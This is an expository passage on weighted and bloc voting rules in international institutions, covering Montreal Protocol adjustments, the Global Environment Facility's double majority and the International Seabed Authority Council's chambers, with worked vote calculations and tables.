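The parties combined the two methods to regulate HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners and damage the ozone layer less. In 1990 the parties listed HCFCs as "transitional substances" and required only reports on them. A 1992 amendment imposed controls on them. Adjustments could then change the schedule, sometimes with very small edits. The Vienna adjustment replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for developed countries' limit, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records.

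The 2007 adjustment required much more of developing countries. It brought their final deadline forward by ten years and added interim cuts, and the parties promised stable and sufficient funding. It also left an allowance for servicing existing equipment between 2030 and 2040, averaging 2.5 percent of each country's earlier level. Delegates revisited this allowance in July 2025, agreed to keep it, and concluded that they needed no formal decision, according to *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), an account of that year's meeting by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a daily reporting service.

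The Quito adjustment loosened controls, so parties can use Article 2(9) to relax controls as well as tighten them. They have apparently adopted no adjustment since. None appears in the secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, where the parties adopted 22 decisions.

### A vote that nobody has called

The power to bind dissenters has existed since the treaty took effect in 1989, but the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. None of these adjustments is known to have gone to a vote, so no state is known to have been bound by one it voted against.

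The parties have avoided votes on other matters too, even when this delayed a decision. In November 2003 they deadlocked over how much methyl bromide farmers could continue to use after the phase-out date. They reached agreement at an extraordinary meeting the following March, according to the US appeals court ruling *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006).

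In 2025 the parties did the same over a single committee seat. Czechia nominated itself to the committee that reviews compliance, and Russia objected that their regional group had not agreed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists 24 countries that spoke in support of Czechia, while Kyrgyzstan supported Russia. Shortly after midnight the parties postponed the decision to an extraordinary meeting. By the time they met in Bangkok in July 2026, the regional group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties elected the new members by acclamation in a meeting that lasted fifty minutes.

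More often, the parties leave a matter undecided. At the 2026 meeting in Kigali, they could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, so they adopted no decision on either.

This record shows that states can accept a treaty with such a voting rule and tighten their obligations under it many times, but not what would happen if a large state lost a vote and refused to comply.

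The parties can put pressure on a state that breaks its limits. In 2025 the compliance committee recommended suspending North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, after repeated reminders that it was producing and using too much. The Bulletin describes this as the first such recommendation in the treaty's history. The case concerned North Korea's failure to meet its commitments, not an adjustment it had opposed.

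### Consent given in advance

International law generally bases a state's obligations on its consent, and a state that votes against a measure has not consented to it. Gallagher's study lists decision-making without unanimity as one of the Montreal Protocol's innovations in international rulemaking.

The usual justification for binding a state that voted no is that it consented when it joined the treaty, because it accepted Article 2(9) and with it the possibility of losing a vote. This consent is legally sufficient. Governments often agree to be bound by future decisions whose content they do not yet know, for instance when they accept a court's jurisdiction.

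The argument is weaker on fairness, because a government may have agreed to much milder terms. The 1987 treaty required CFCs to fall by half. Five years later, developed countries faced a complete phase-out by 1996. If one of them had opposed both changes, it could reasonably have complained that this was a different treaty from the one it joined.

The parties cannot use Article 2(9) to regulate a new chemical or to give themselves new powers, so a government knows from the start which of its industries are exposed. But the article does not limit the size of an adjustment. For a manufacturer, moving from a 50 percent cut to a ban may be a bigger change than new controls on a chemical it does not make.

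Under the London text, a government can also withdraw by giving notice once four years have passed since it took on the first limits on CFCs. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice, while an adjustment normally takes effect six months after governments are notified of it. A government that gave notice on the day it learned of an unwelcome adjustment would therefore still be bound by it for about six months.

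States also have strong reasons not to withdraw. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot reject one adjustment and keep the rest. If it leaves, the remaining parties must ban trade with it in the controlled chemicals, and a developing country would also lose its support from the Multilateral Fund. These consequences help keep the treaty together, but they also make a state's continued membership weaker evidence that it accepts each new adjustment.

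Bloc majorities also answer part of the objection. A developed country can be bound against its vote only if most of the developed countries voting, which have broadly similar obligations, supported the measure. This offers some reassurance against exploitation by developing countries, though not by other developed countries.

### *NRDC v. EPA* and the limits of domestic law

A decision can bind a state internationally and still be unenforceable in its own courts. In *NRDC v. EPA*, the best-known US case on the Montreal Protocol, the court made this distinction for a different kind of decision.

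The treaty banned methyl bromide in developed countries after 2004, except for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". At their extraordinary meeting in March 2004, the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States in 2005. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, with the rest coming from existing stocks. Under the conditions they agreed, a country was to take its available stocks into account and allow new production only after taking all feasible steps to reduce use.

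The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amount. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that the agency had ignored the conditions by failing to deduct all existing stocks from new production and by letting non-critical users draw on those stocks. The group's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

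The D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in August 2006. It accepted that the group could sue, because some of its nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer as a result of the rule. But it held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law'" under the US Clean Air Act, and that federal courts could not enforce them. The treaty contained only an "agreement to agree" on critical uses, and the details the parties later filled in were political commitments, which governments were to enforce by negotiation.

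The court gave a constitutional reason for this reading. If such decisions were enforceable like statutes, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate. The judges imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany, after which officials met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They wrote that nobody would think this had changed US law. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on an international law blog, noted how much attention this part of the opinion attracted.

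The ruling did not cover adjustments. Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, and the court pointed out that Congress had treated decisions and adjustments differently. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so Congress had written future adjustments into US law in advance. The court did not decide whether that raises the same constitutional problem. Judge Edwards stressed in a concurring opinion that the holding was "precise and limited".

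Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to go no further. If the parties had later adopted a faster schedule, it would have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA would have needed a new act of Congress to carry it out under that provision.

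## Counting countries and counting money: the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) also requires two majorities, but it does not divide its members into blocs. If its Council votes, it counts the votes twice, first giving each state one vote and then weighting each state's vote by its financial contributions. A decision needs 60 percent in both counts. This *double weighted majority* came out of a dispute between developing countries, which wanted the UN's voting model, and donors, which wanted the World Bank's.

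### From a World Bank pilot to a shared institution

The facility began with finance ministries. In September 1989 the French finance minister offered 900 million francs over three years for environmental projects and suggested that the World Bank run the programme. Germany backed the idea, and the Bank worked out the details in talks with likely donors. Twenty-seven delegations, nine of them from developing countries, attended the final session in November 1990 (Sjoberg 1999, *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility*).

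Governments agreed on a three-year pilot of the Global Environment Facility with about $1 billion. The World Bank managed it jointly with the UN's development and environment programmes, but the Bank held the money, ran daily business, convened the participants' meetings and took charge of the investment projects. A state had to contribute about $5.6 million, at 1993 exchange rates, to take part.

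Developing countries gained leverage in 1992, when governments signed treaties on climate change and biodiversity at the Rio Earth Summit. Both treaties needed a body to channel money to poorer countries, and their members accepted the GEF only for an interim period and on condition that it reformed. Jakobeit points out that developing countries had more bargaining power than in debt negotiations because donors needed their cooperation.

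Shortly before Rio, the pilot's participants agreed to rule out both one vote per country and votes based purely on contributions. In Rome in March 1993, most developed countries proposed a single count of votes, with each state getting a basic share plus a share based on its contribution. Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77 and China, rejected any weighting by contribution. Some of the larger ones also complained that none of the options reflected their economic and environmental importance.

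Two months later, in Beijing, the developing countries changed their position. They wanted a large fund, and Sjoberg reports that they had come to see weighted votes as an incentive for donors to pay into it. A double majority let them accept weighted votes while keeping a separate count in which each country had one vote, so large contributions could not make up for a lack of support among countries. The Multilateral Fund had already set a loose precedent. European donors still preferred a single vote total, but by September the double majority was gaining support.

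The two sides then argued about the threshold. In Cartagena in December 1993, the Group of 77 wanted a simple majority in each count and the developed countries wanted between 60 and 75 percent. They also disagreed about the number of Council seats, who would chair the Council and how often all the participants would meet, and the talks collapsed.

In Geneva the following March, one negotiator from each side met with the facility's chairman, Mohamed El-Ashry. They made little progress until he offered a two-page compromise. It set the threshold at 60 percent, the bottom of the developed countries' range, on the argument that a high threshold would encourage members to reach consensus. Developing countries received 16 of the 32 Council seats, developed countries 14, and the former communist states of Europe and the Soviet Union two. The negotiators finished at three in the morning on 16 March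 1994.

Sjoberg interprets the outcome both as a division of power and as a balance between legitimacy and efficiency. The evidence fits both explanations, because each side appealed to principles that favoured its own influence. Developing countries, which outnumbered the donors, argued for democracy, and the donors, which had the money, argued for efficiency.

### How a vote would work

The voting rule is paragraph 25 of GEF's founding text, the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011). It became paragraph 26 in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the version submitted to the Assembly, where all participants meet. GEF's (2024) rules of procedure add the practical details. Together, these documents set out the following sequence.

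1. The Council tries to reach consensus.
2. If "all practicable efforts" fail on a matter of substance, any one of the 32 members may require a formal vote.
3. Every member receives the motion in writing, and the Council votes at its next meeting. It normally meets in June and December, so this takes about six months.
4. Each member announces a yes, a no, an abstention or non-participation for every state it represents.
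5. The motion passes if the states voting yes make up 60 percent of all participants and have provided 60 percent of all contributions.

The 186 participants form 32 constituencies, with an average of almost six states each. A Council member casts the votes of the states in its constituency, and the seat itself carries no extra vote. A member may split these votes, so the Australian member, who also represents New Zealand and South Korea, could vote yes for two of the three countries and no for the other. The sixteen developing-country seats therefore give those countries more voices in debate but no extra votes.

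Both counts use the whole membership as the denominator, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no, unlike under the Montreal Protocol.

The second count includes only what states have actually contributed since the pilot began, including the grant value of projects they financed alongside the pilot under its arrangements. This helped the United States, which had refused to pay into the pilot's core fund and financed parallel projects instead.

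Some decisions are not made by double majority. The Council can change its rules of procedure only by consensus. Changes to the founding text need consensus in the Assembly and then adoption by the World Bank and the two UN programmes. A state that could never block a project in a vote can therefore still block a change to the voting system.

A few Council members can also delay a decision. Between meetings, the chief executive can circulate a proposal that takes effect unless a member objects, in which case it goes to the next meeting. If the proposal involves money, two thirds of the members must also reply. Four members can bring a project back to the Council if they think it breaks the facility's rules.

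### Who can pass and who can block

With 186 participants, 60 percent is 111.6, so a motion needs 112 yes votes. Any 75 states can block it by withholding their support.

The effect on developing countries depends on how many of the participants are developing countries. If *D* participants are not, and all of them vote yes, the motion needs votes from 112 − *D* of the 186 − *D* developing countries. This is less than half when *D* is greater than 38.

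| Participants outside the developing group | Developing countries | Developing-country votes needed | Share of developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 156 | 82 | 52.6% |
| 38 | 148 | 74 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 136 | 62 | 45.6% |

The Montreal Protocol has fifty states outside its developing bloc, including many former communist countries. If all fifty took part in the GEF, they could win the count of countries with the support of only 62 of the 136 developing countries, even if the other 74 voted no. A group of only thirty rich states would need a majority of the developing countries to join them. The rule thus prevents a small group of rich donors from overriding a majority of developing countries, but it does not prevent a broader coalition of donors and former communist states from doing so.

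In the second count, states that have provided more than 40 percent of the money can block a decision. In Geneva in 1994, the United States pledged $430 million, Japan slightly less, Germany $240 million and France $143 million, out of a total of about $2 billion. On those figures alone, no donor could have blocked a decision by itself, but the United States and Japan could have done so together, as could the United States, Germany and France by a narrow margin.

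The four largest donors also pledged about 60 percent between them, roughly enough to win the money count even if all 22 other donors opposed them. A majority of donor countries therefore has no guaranteed veto either, and a small donor depends on larger ones to share its objections.

The sums are now much larger. Lattanzio's report for the US Congress, *International Environmental Financing* (2011), lists funding rounds up to 2010 totaling about $16 billion. The three later rounds listed in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025) add almost $14 billion. If donors have paid what they pledged, a blocking coalition must have contributed a little more than $12 billion of the $30 billion total.

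Because contributions accumulate, voting weights change slowly. If past contributions total $30 billion, a donor that provided a fifth of them and pays nothing towards a new round of $5 billion would still have about 17 percent of the weight. A new donor that pays $1 billion into that round would get less than 3 percent. The rule therefore favours established donors over new ones, even those that have stopped contributing.

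The GEF's double majority is not a true bloc majority, because neither count measures whether most developing countries or most donors agree. Every state appears in both counts, including the developing countries that contribute (eight of the 26 countries that pledged in 1994). The rule resembles a bloc majority because developing countries dominate the count of countries and rich countries dominate the count of contributions. Donors are too few to reach 112 votes by themselves, and developing countries have paid too little to reach 60 percent of contributions, so each side needs some support from the other, but not necessarily from a majority of it.

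### The case for count and account

O'Neill and Peleg proposed a rule called voting by count and account, and they cite the GEF's voting rule as close to it. They took the idea for their proposal from the synagogue election in Kremsier, in which five members who paid most of the tithes opposed the other forty.

Rabbi Krochmal upheld the double requirement but found a way for the forty to win. The official's salary was to come partly from a fund to which members contributed per person. The poorer members had paid a larger share of this fund than they usually paid of the community's costs, so Krochmal calculated that the forty had most of the relevant money. In another ruling he argued that the poor deserved a voice because their small payments were a greater sacrifice for them.

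His solution shows that the choice of which payments to count matters a great deal. The GEF's negotiators faced the same choice, and they decided to include spending alongside the pilot and to add up contributions over the facility's whole life. Counting only the latest round would have given new donors more weight and lapsed donors none.

O'Neill and Peleg see a further parallel in the need for a rule that both sides can live with. If the losing side in the Kremsier congregation had appealed to the state, the appeal would have divided the community and reduced its independence. An international organisation has no higher authority to appeal to, but its losing members may stop cooperating.

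The mathematical argument rests on a theorem that Peleg published in 1991. The theorem uses the Shapley–Shubik index, which defines a member's power as its chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one by one in random order. By this measure, count and account always distributes power at least as equally as voting by money alone, and it is at least as favourable to large members as giving each member one vote. The theorem extends to thresholds other than 50 percent, so it is also relevant to the GEF's rule.

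Other compromises do not offer this guarantee. O'Neill and Peleg give the example of five members whose contributions are in the proportions 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10. If votes are proportional to contributions, the smallest and largest members can form a majority, since together they have 13 of the 25 units. Suppose the organisation tries to help small members by dividing a quarter of the votes equally and the rest by contribution. The smallest member's share rises from 12 to 14 percent, but the largest member's falls from 40 to 35, so together they have only 49 percent. The three middle members have the other 51 percent and can win on their own. The smallest member now has no power, despite its larger share, because no majority needs its votes.

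The table gives the Shapley–Shubik index for this example under four rules, each with a majority threshold.

| Rule | Largest member | Each middle member | Smallest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by contribution | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| A quarter of votes divided equally, the rest by contribution | 50% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Count and account | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| One vote each | 20% | 20% | 20% |

O'Neill and Peleg also expect count and account to be easy to negotiate, because 50 percent is a natural threshold and any other number looks arbitrary. The GEF's history is evidence against this, since the developed countries argued for higher thresholds and the two sides settled on one of them.

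The higher threshold also makes their test on UN voting records a weaker guide to the facility, because the test assumed two thresholds of 50 percent. At 60 percent, decisions may be much harder to pass. If all 186 participants voted at random, a motion would have a 47 percent chance of winning more than half the votes but only about a 0.3 percent chance of winning the 112 needed for 60 percent, on the country count alone. Governments do not vote at random, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much harder it can be to reach 60 percent than 50 percent in a large organisation.

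### A Council that has never been known to vote

Jakobeit found that the Council took no formal votes between 1994 and 2004. Lattanzio reported in May 2011 that it still had not taken one, and no later vote is known. *Organization*, the GEF's current description of its governance, states that the Council approves the facility's programme of projects by consensus.

The waiting period is one reason to avoid a vote, since few members would want to hold up funding for six months to settle a disagreement. The Council can deal with objections more easily by approving projects and taking written comments afterwards. In June 2025 it considered 14 projects and programmes worth $190.9 million. Many members worried that a few agencies were handling too much of the money, and one objected to plans for a project in a country that was not eligible for development aid. The Council approved the whole package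 and gave members another month to send written comments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

A member can thus record a concern without stopping everyone else's projects. But when the Council approves many projects together, a state that dislikes one of them has to decide whether opposing it is worth delaying the rest.

### Who decides how much money there is

The Council can decide by double majority how to use the facility's money, but not how much a donor contributes. Donors negotiate a new round of funding, called a *replenishment*, every four years, and each government decides how much to pledge.

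The negotiations over the voting rule showed how much influence donors had. In Beijing in 1993, participants discussed a fund of $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion. Germany and France tied their contributions to that of the United States, and France suggested paying a third of the American amount. The US delegation could obtain only about $100 million a year from its government, and Japan was reluctant to pay more than the United States. The target fell to $2 billion, even though several smaller donors had prepared for a larger fund.

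Developing countries had said that their cooperation on governance depended on a large replenishment. When they had to accept the lower figure or walk away, they accepted it but warned that they would go no lower. No voting rule could have helped them, because the shortage came from a few donors' budgets.

Donors also used their money to bargain over governance. Sjoberg describes a rumour in Cartagena that one developed country had drawn up a "price list" of how much each concession would cost in funding. During the talks, the French government decided its negotiators had conceded too much. It withdrew its support for the compromise proposals and warned that it might reduce its contribution. Germany could not confirm its intended share, and the meeting ended amid accusations of blackmail.

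France contributed in the end, but it also set up a separate French Global Environment Facility that it could control completely. A donor that dislikes sharing decisions can spend its money elsewhere, which limits how far the other members can push it.

A government's pledge does not guarantee payment if its legislature controls the budget. The GEF allows donors to make part of a pledge conditional on legislative approval. For the 2011 budget year, the US administration requested $175 million for the facility and Congress provided $90 million, according to Lattanzio. This shortfall affected the facility's income more than many Council decisions could, and it arose entirely outside the Council.

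Donors pledged $5.33 billion in the eighth replenishment, compared with $4.1 billion in the seventh. Talks on the ninth began in 2025, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many expected them to be difficult because of geopolitical changes and shifting donor priorities. A separate GEF fund for the least developed countries had already run out of money, so seven proposals that had passed their technical checks had to wait.

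The member states of the climate, biodiversity and other treaties that use the facility set the priorities for its funding under those treaties and decide which countries are eligible, and the Council must follow their decisions. Developing countries therefore influence the purposes of the spending through the treaties, while donors decide the total. The Council's double majority applies only to decisions within those limits.

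### Proposals for the World Bank and the IMF

The GEF's example encouraged proposals for double majorities at the much larger institutions whose voting system developing countries had resisted. In 2003 the German development ministry suggested a double majority for some decisions of the World Bank's Executive Board. In a paper for the ministry the following year, Jakobeit recommended a two-year trial.

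The plan covered projects, lending programmes and staffing. Finance and general strategy would stay under the existing rules, because the Bank borrows on financial markets and needs a top credit rating to borrow cheaply. Jakobeit argued that a wider role for borrowers need not endanger that rating. Regional development banks already required special majorities of their regional members for some decisions, apparently without harming their finances.

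Germany defined its double majority as a majority of shareholders plus a majority of developing countries, and presented this as the GEF's practice. The GEF does not count developing countries separately, so Germany's proposal would have given them stronger protection than the GEF's own rule.

In 2004, 35 high-income countries held about 60 percent of the votes at the Bank and could pass ordinary decisions without any borrower's support. Germany also wanted to restore the Bank's basic votes to their original level, but this would have raised the developing countries' share only from 40 to 43 percent, leaving them in the minority. Requiring a separate majority of developing countries would have changed more, because they could then have blocked a project or programme even if every rich country supported it.

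This was awkward to put into practice because eight of the Board's 24 directors represented both industrialised countries and developing or former communist ones, and the Bank's charter required each director to cast a single block of votes. Jakobeit suggested that these eight vote once in each group during the trial, which would give the industrialised group 13 votes and the other group 19.

If each director's vote counted equally, the eight mixed constituencies would hold a majority of the 13 votes on the industrialised side, so they could approve a decision there against all five directors who represented only industrialised countries. Weighting the votes within each group would avoid this problem but bring back the inequality that the reform was supposed to reduce.

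The larger obstacle was the procedure for changing the charter. An amendment needed three fifths of the Bank's members and 85 percent of the votes. This rule is itself a form of count and account, with a very high threshold for money. The United States, which had the most voting power to lose, held 16.4 percent of the votes and could block an amendment alone. Jakobeit described the early reactions as lukewarm and proposed the trial partly to reduce resistance to a permanent change.

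The Bretton Woods Project's later proposal for a double majority at the IMF faced the same barrier. Neither institution has adopted a double majority for its ordinary decisions.

The GEF's pilot was due to end after three years, so donors that wanted a permanent facility had to agree on new rules. Reformers of the Bank and the Fund lacked this advantage because the old rules there continue unless members agree to change them. O'Neill and Peleg draw a similar lesson from the European Union, where in 1994 Germany's governing party suggested counting population as well as states. France, which had as many votes as Germany but fewer people, opposed the change at a conference in 1997.

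## Separate chambers: the Council of the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates deep-sea mining. Its Council sorts its members into blocs and counts each bloc's votes separately, unlike the Global Environment Facility's Council. Most commercial interest in deep-sea mining is in polymetallic nodules, seabed lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific.

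The Council's blocs, or chambers, group states by what they stand to gain or lose from seabed metals, as well as by wealth. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority without chambers. An agreement in July 1994 added them, a few months before the Convention took effect.

### Thirty-six seats and four chambers

The Assembly, which includes every member of the Authority, elects the Council. The 1994 agreement, reproduced in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 3. Decision-Making*, divides the Council's 36 seats into five groups.

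| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | States with more than 2 percent of world consumption or net imports of the metals in question | Its own |
| B | 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Its own |
| C | 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals, including at least two developing states that depend heavily on them | Its own |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands, landlocked states and states with large populations | One chamber with the developing states in E |
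| E | 18 | States chosen for geographical balance | Developing states join D's chamber, and the rest have none |

The developed states in group E are therefore the only members outside every chamber. Group E must include at least one state from each of five world regions, two of which are Eastern Europe and "Western Europe and Others", so it will normally include at least two developed states. That leaves at most 22 states in the developing countries' chamber.

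The three small chambers can mix rich and poor states. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Australia and Chile to seats in group C. Both export metals mined on land, so they could lose money if seabed mining lowered prices.

### What the industrial states wanted changed

Under the 1982 text, set out in the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, the Council had almost the same 36 seats but counted all votes together. Some matters, such as instructions to the Authority's own mining company, needed two thirds of the votes. Policy, the budget and control over mining needed three quarters. A few of the most sensitive matters, including the mining regulations, needed consensus.

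If every member voted, ten could block a three-quarters decision and thirteen could block a two-thirds decision. The consumer and investor groups had only eight seats between them, and at least one seat in each group had to go to an Eastern European socialist state. Even if the other six members voted together, they would have needed four more votes to block a budget decision.

In January 1982 President Ronald Reagan demanded that each state's say in seabed decisions reflect its economic interests and financial contributions. He also objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, limits on seabed production, and amendments that could bind the United States without the Senate's approval. The United States voted against the Convention that April, and the other large Western economies did not ratify it in the 1980s either.

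The UN Secretary-General later held informal consultations to find terms that these states could accept. *Rationale for the ISA Council to Direct the ISA Legal and Technical* (2023), a briefing note by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that campaigns on ocean protection, quotes the records of two rounds. In 1991 participants stressed that anyone dealing with the Authority had to be confident of fair and objective treatment. By June 1992 they generally agreed that the Council should not be able to deny access to an applicant its experts had found qualified. The fear was presumably that a majority would reject a Western company for political reasons.

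The table shows what changed in 1994, assuming that all 36 members vote.

| Matter | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, budget, control of mining | 27 votes | 24 votes, and no chamber has a majority against |
| Instructions to the Authority's mining company, agreements with other organisations | 24 votes | The same as for policy |
| Mining regulations, sharing of proceeds | Consensus | Consensus |
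| Rejecting a plan of work that the experts recommend | Consensus of all members except the applicant's state or sponsor | 24 votes, including a majority in every chamber |
| Approving a plan of work that the experts do not recommend | 27 votes | 24 votes, and no chamber has a majority against |

Industrial states gained most in their power to block ordinary decisions. Three members of a small chamber can now block a budget or a policy. Blocking either one used to take ten members.

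The industrial states lost some protection on plans of work. The Convention already had a special procedure for rejecting a recommended plan, stricter than the one Pew describes as an addition of 1994. Under the Convention's procedure, any single member other than the applicant's own state or sponsor could save a recommended plan by refusing to join a consensus against it. Since 1994, saving a plan has taken two members of the same small chamber, or a larger number elsewhere. The industrial states may not have minded much, since they could expect two friendly votes among the investors.

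The agreement also prevents the Assembly from bypassing the Council's chambers. Each of the Authority's more than 170 members, most of them developing countries, has one vote in the Assembly. But on any matter that also falls to the Council, the Assembly must base its decision on the Council's recommendation, and if it disagrees, it can only send the matter back. Without this limit, a Council majority blocked by a chamber could have taken the same proposal to the Assembly and won there.

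### An ordinary decision with all 36 voting

Suppose the Council votes on whether to create a staff of inspectors to check on mining companies. The proposal needs 24 votes. If 33 members support it but three of the four investors oppose it, it fails, because a majority of the investors' chamber opposes it. Under the 1982 rule, it would have passed with six more votes than it needed.

If only two of the four investors vote no, the proposal passes 34 to 2, because an even split in their chamber is not a majority against it.

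The agreement requires a majority in each chamber only to reject a recommended plan of work. An ordinary decision of substance must not be "opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers", so it can pass without majority support in every chamber. Secondary accounts often wrongly state that every decision needs a majority in each chamber.

The mistake makes the small chambers look more powerful than they are. If every chamber had to approve, two investors could block the inspectors by voting no, and all four could block them by abstaining. Under the actual rule, if all four abstain, the proposal can still pass with 22 of the remaining 32 votes, because the Council's rules of procedure (International Seabed Authority, 1996) treat members who abstain as not voting. Some accounts also count five chambers, probably because there are five groups of seats. *Towards the abyss*, a report critical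 of seabed mining, correctly refers to "all four chambers" in describing how the Council can reject an application.

The developing countries' chamber adds very little to its members' power to block decisions. If it has 22 members, 12 of them must vote no to block a decision in the chamber, but 13 no votes from anywhere in the Council are enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. The chamber therefore lets developing countries block a decision with one fewer vote, while the investors' chamber lets investors do so with ten fewer. The larger bloc in the Montreal Protocol also gains little from a separate count on top of a two-thirds rule.

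### Rejecting a recommended plan of work

A company or government that wants to explore or mine submits a plan of work to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts whom the Council elects. The Commission recommends approval or rejection, or makes no recommendation. It decides by a simple majority of the members who vote, so 21 votes are enough if all 41 take part.

If the Commission recommends approval, which 21 experts can do at full attendance, the Council can reject the plan only with 24 votes that include a majority in every chamber. Suppose 34 members vote to reject the plan and two consumers vote against rejection. The consumers' chamber is then tied two to two, so the plan is approved.

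To succeed, opponents need at least three votes in each of the three small chambers and twelve in a developing countries' chamber of 22. That makes 21 votes, and they need three more from anywhere in the Council.

Opponents also face a deadline. The plan counts as approved if the Council reaches no decision within a prescribed period, normally 60 days, though the Council can set a longer one. In 2026 the Council met from 9 to 19 March and from 13 to 24 July, so a 60-day period that began at the end of the March meeting would have run out in May. To vote in time, opponents would have needed an extension or a special session, which a member can obtain with the support of a Council majority.

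On other matters, the Council may postpone a vote whenever it thinks consensus is still possible, and this delay helps those who oppose change. But postponing a vote on a recommended plan without extending the deadline helps the applicant.

Pew writes that two abstentions in a four-member chamber would save a plan just as two votes against rejection would. This does not fit the Council's definition of "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. If two members abstain and the other two vote to reject, the chamber votes to reject by two to zero. Abstentions can still make it easier to save a plan, because if the two remaining members disagree, one supporter is enough for a tie.

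### Chambers protect whoever gains from the default

The Authority would have no inspectors unless the Council agreed to them, so the investors' chamber could protect companies that didn't want to be inspected. A recommended plan of work, however, is approved unless the Council rejects it, so a chamber's votes can protect the applicant but not a state that the mine would harm.

Suppose the Commission recommends a large nickel mine on the seabed, and all four exporters in group C expect it to ruin their mines on land. They and 30 other members vote to reject it, but two investors vote against rejection, so the plan goes ahead. On an ordinary decision, three of those exporters could have blocked the Council.

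The exporters also cannot count on compensation. Measures to protect developing states from the economic effects of seabed mining need consensus in the Council, so a single member can block them, and the default is to do nothing. Although the exporters have their own chamber, both defaults work against them in the situation that threatens them most.

The Commission can reverse the default by recommending rejection or making no recommendation, in which case the plan fails unless the Council votes to approve it. Approval is then an ordinary decision of substance, so it needs 24 votes, and three members of a small chamber can block it.

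Governments argued over this power in 2023. Nauru had announced in 2021 that it intended to sponsor a mining application, and the Authority still had no regulations for commercial mining. Germany and the Netherlands suggested that the Council instruct the Commission to report on any such application without making a recommendation, or at least without recommending approval or rejection. Pew lists France, Canada, Brazil, Chile and Palau among the other states that supported these or similar ideas. Australia, China, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Singapore and other states raised concerns. Some of these states also thought that the Commission could not recommend approval without regulations, but they wanted to leave the decision to the experts.

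Pew argued that the special procedure made sense only if regulations existed. The Council was supposed to write the rules and the Commission to apply them, and the high threshold then prevented governments from rejecting a company that had met every condition. Without regulations, the Commission's experts would in effect have to write the rules themselves, and the Council would be bound by the result. The 1992 record supports this account of the purpose, because it describes the Commission as reviewing applications against criteria that the Authority's rules had already set. But as China pointed out, the agreement contains no exception for applications submitted before the rules exist.

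In March 2023 the Council stated that the Commission was "under no obligation to recommend approval or disapproval", but did not forbid either recommendation.

The same disagreement could decide a vote in 2027, when France, Germany and South Korea will hold three of the four investors' seats. France and Germany supported the proposals to restrict the Commission, and South Korea raised concerns about them. If France and Germany voted to reject a mine the Commission had recommended, South Korea and the fourth investor could block the rejection, even if all 32 other members also voted for it.

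Elections to the Commission may therefore matter more than votes on individual plans. The Council elects the Commission's experts under its ordinary rule for matters of substance, so three members of a small chamber can block a candidate they consider too friendly or too hostile to mining.

### Mining regulations need consensus

The chambers have no role in adopting the mining regulations. The 1994 agreement replaced the Convention's two-thirds and three-quarters majority rules but kept its list of matters that need consensus. That list includes the regulations, so any Council member can block them with a formal objection. The Convention provides for a conciliation committee of up to nine members to seek a compromise, but the committee cannot overrule the objecting member.

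Another default applies if the regulations are late. Under the 1994 agreement, a state that intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it "shall nonetheless consider and provisionally approve such plan of work" based on the Convention and any provisional rules. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that Nauru made this request on 25 June 2021 and that many member states wanted to debate its legal effect.

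Two years later the Council had not finished the regulations. It declared that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without them and said it intended to adopt them in 2025, according to another IISD article, but it missed that date as well.

Whether delay favours mining companies or their opponents depends on what the two-year rule requires. If the Council must provisionally approve an application, a state that wants weak controls can object to every strict draft and then apply with no controls in place. A state that wants no mining can prevent it by objecting to every draft if the Council may refuse the application. The rule's text supports the first reading better than the Council's declaration does, but members have not yet had to choose between the readings in response to an application for commercial mining.

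The regulations were still unfinished after the July 2026 session, where delegates worked from the third version of a consolidated text (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). They made progress on test mining, rules against monopolies and how to tell whether a state controls the company it sponsors, but did not settle the rights of coastal states, the environmental goals or how to put a price on environmental damage. Some delegates expected the Authority to earn little from mining, which would leave little money to share or to compensate exporters of minerals mined on land.

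By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. These countries have no chamber of their own, because the agreement defines the small chambers by consumption, investment and exports. France and Germany, for instance, sit in a chamber for investors, although both have urged caution about mining. The 1994 negotiators identified the main economic interests fairly well, but the largest division among members today is partly about whether to mine at all.

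### No known vote by chamber

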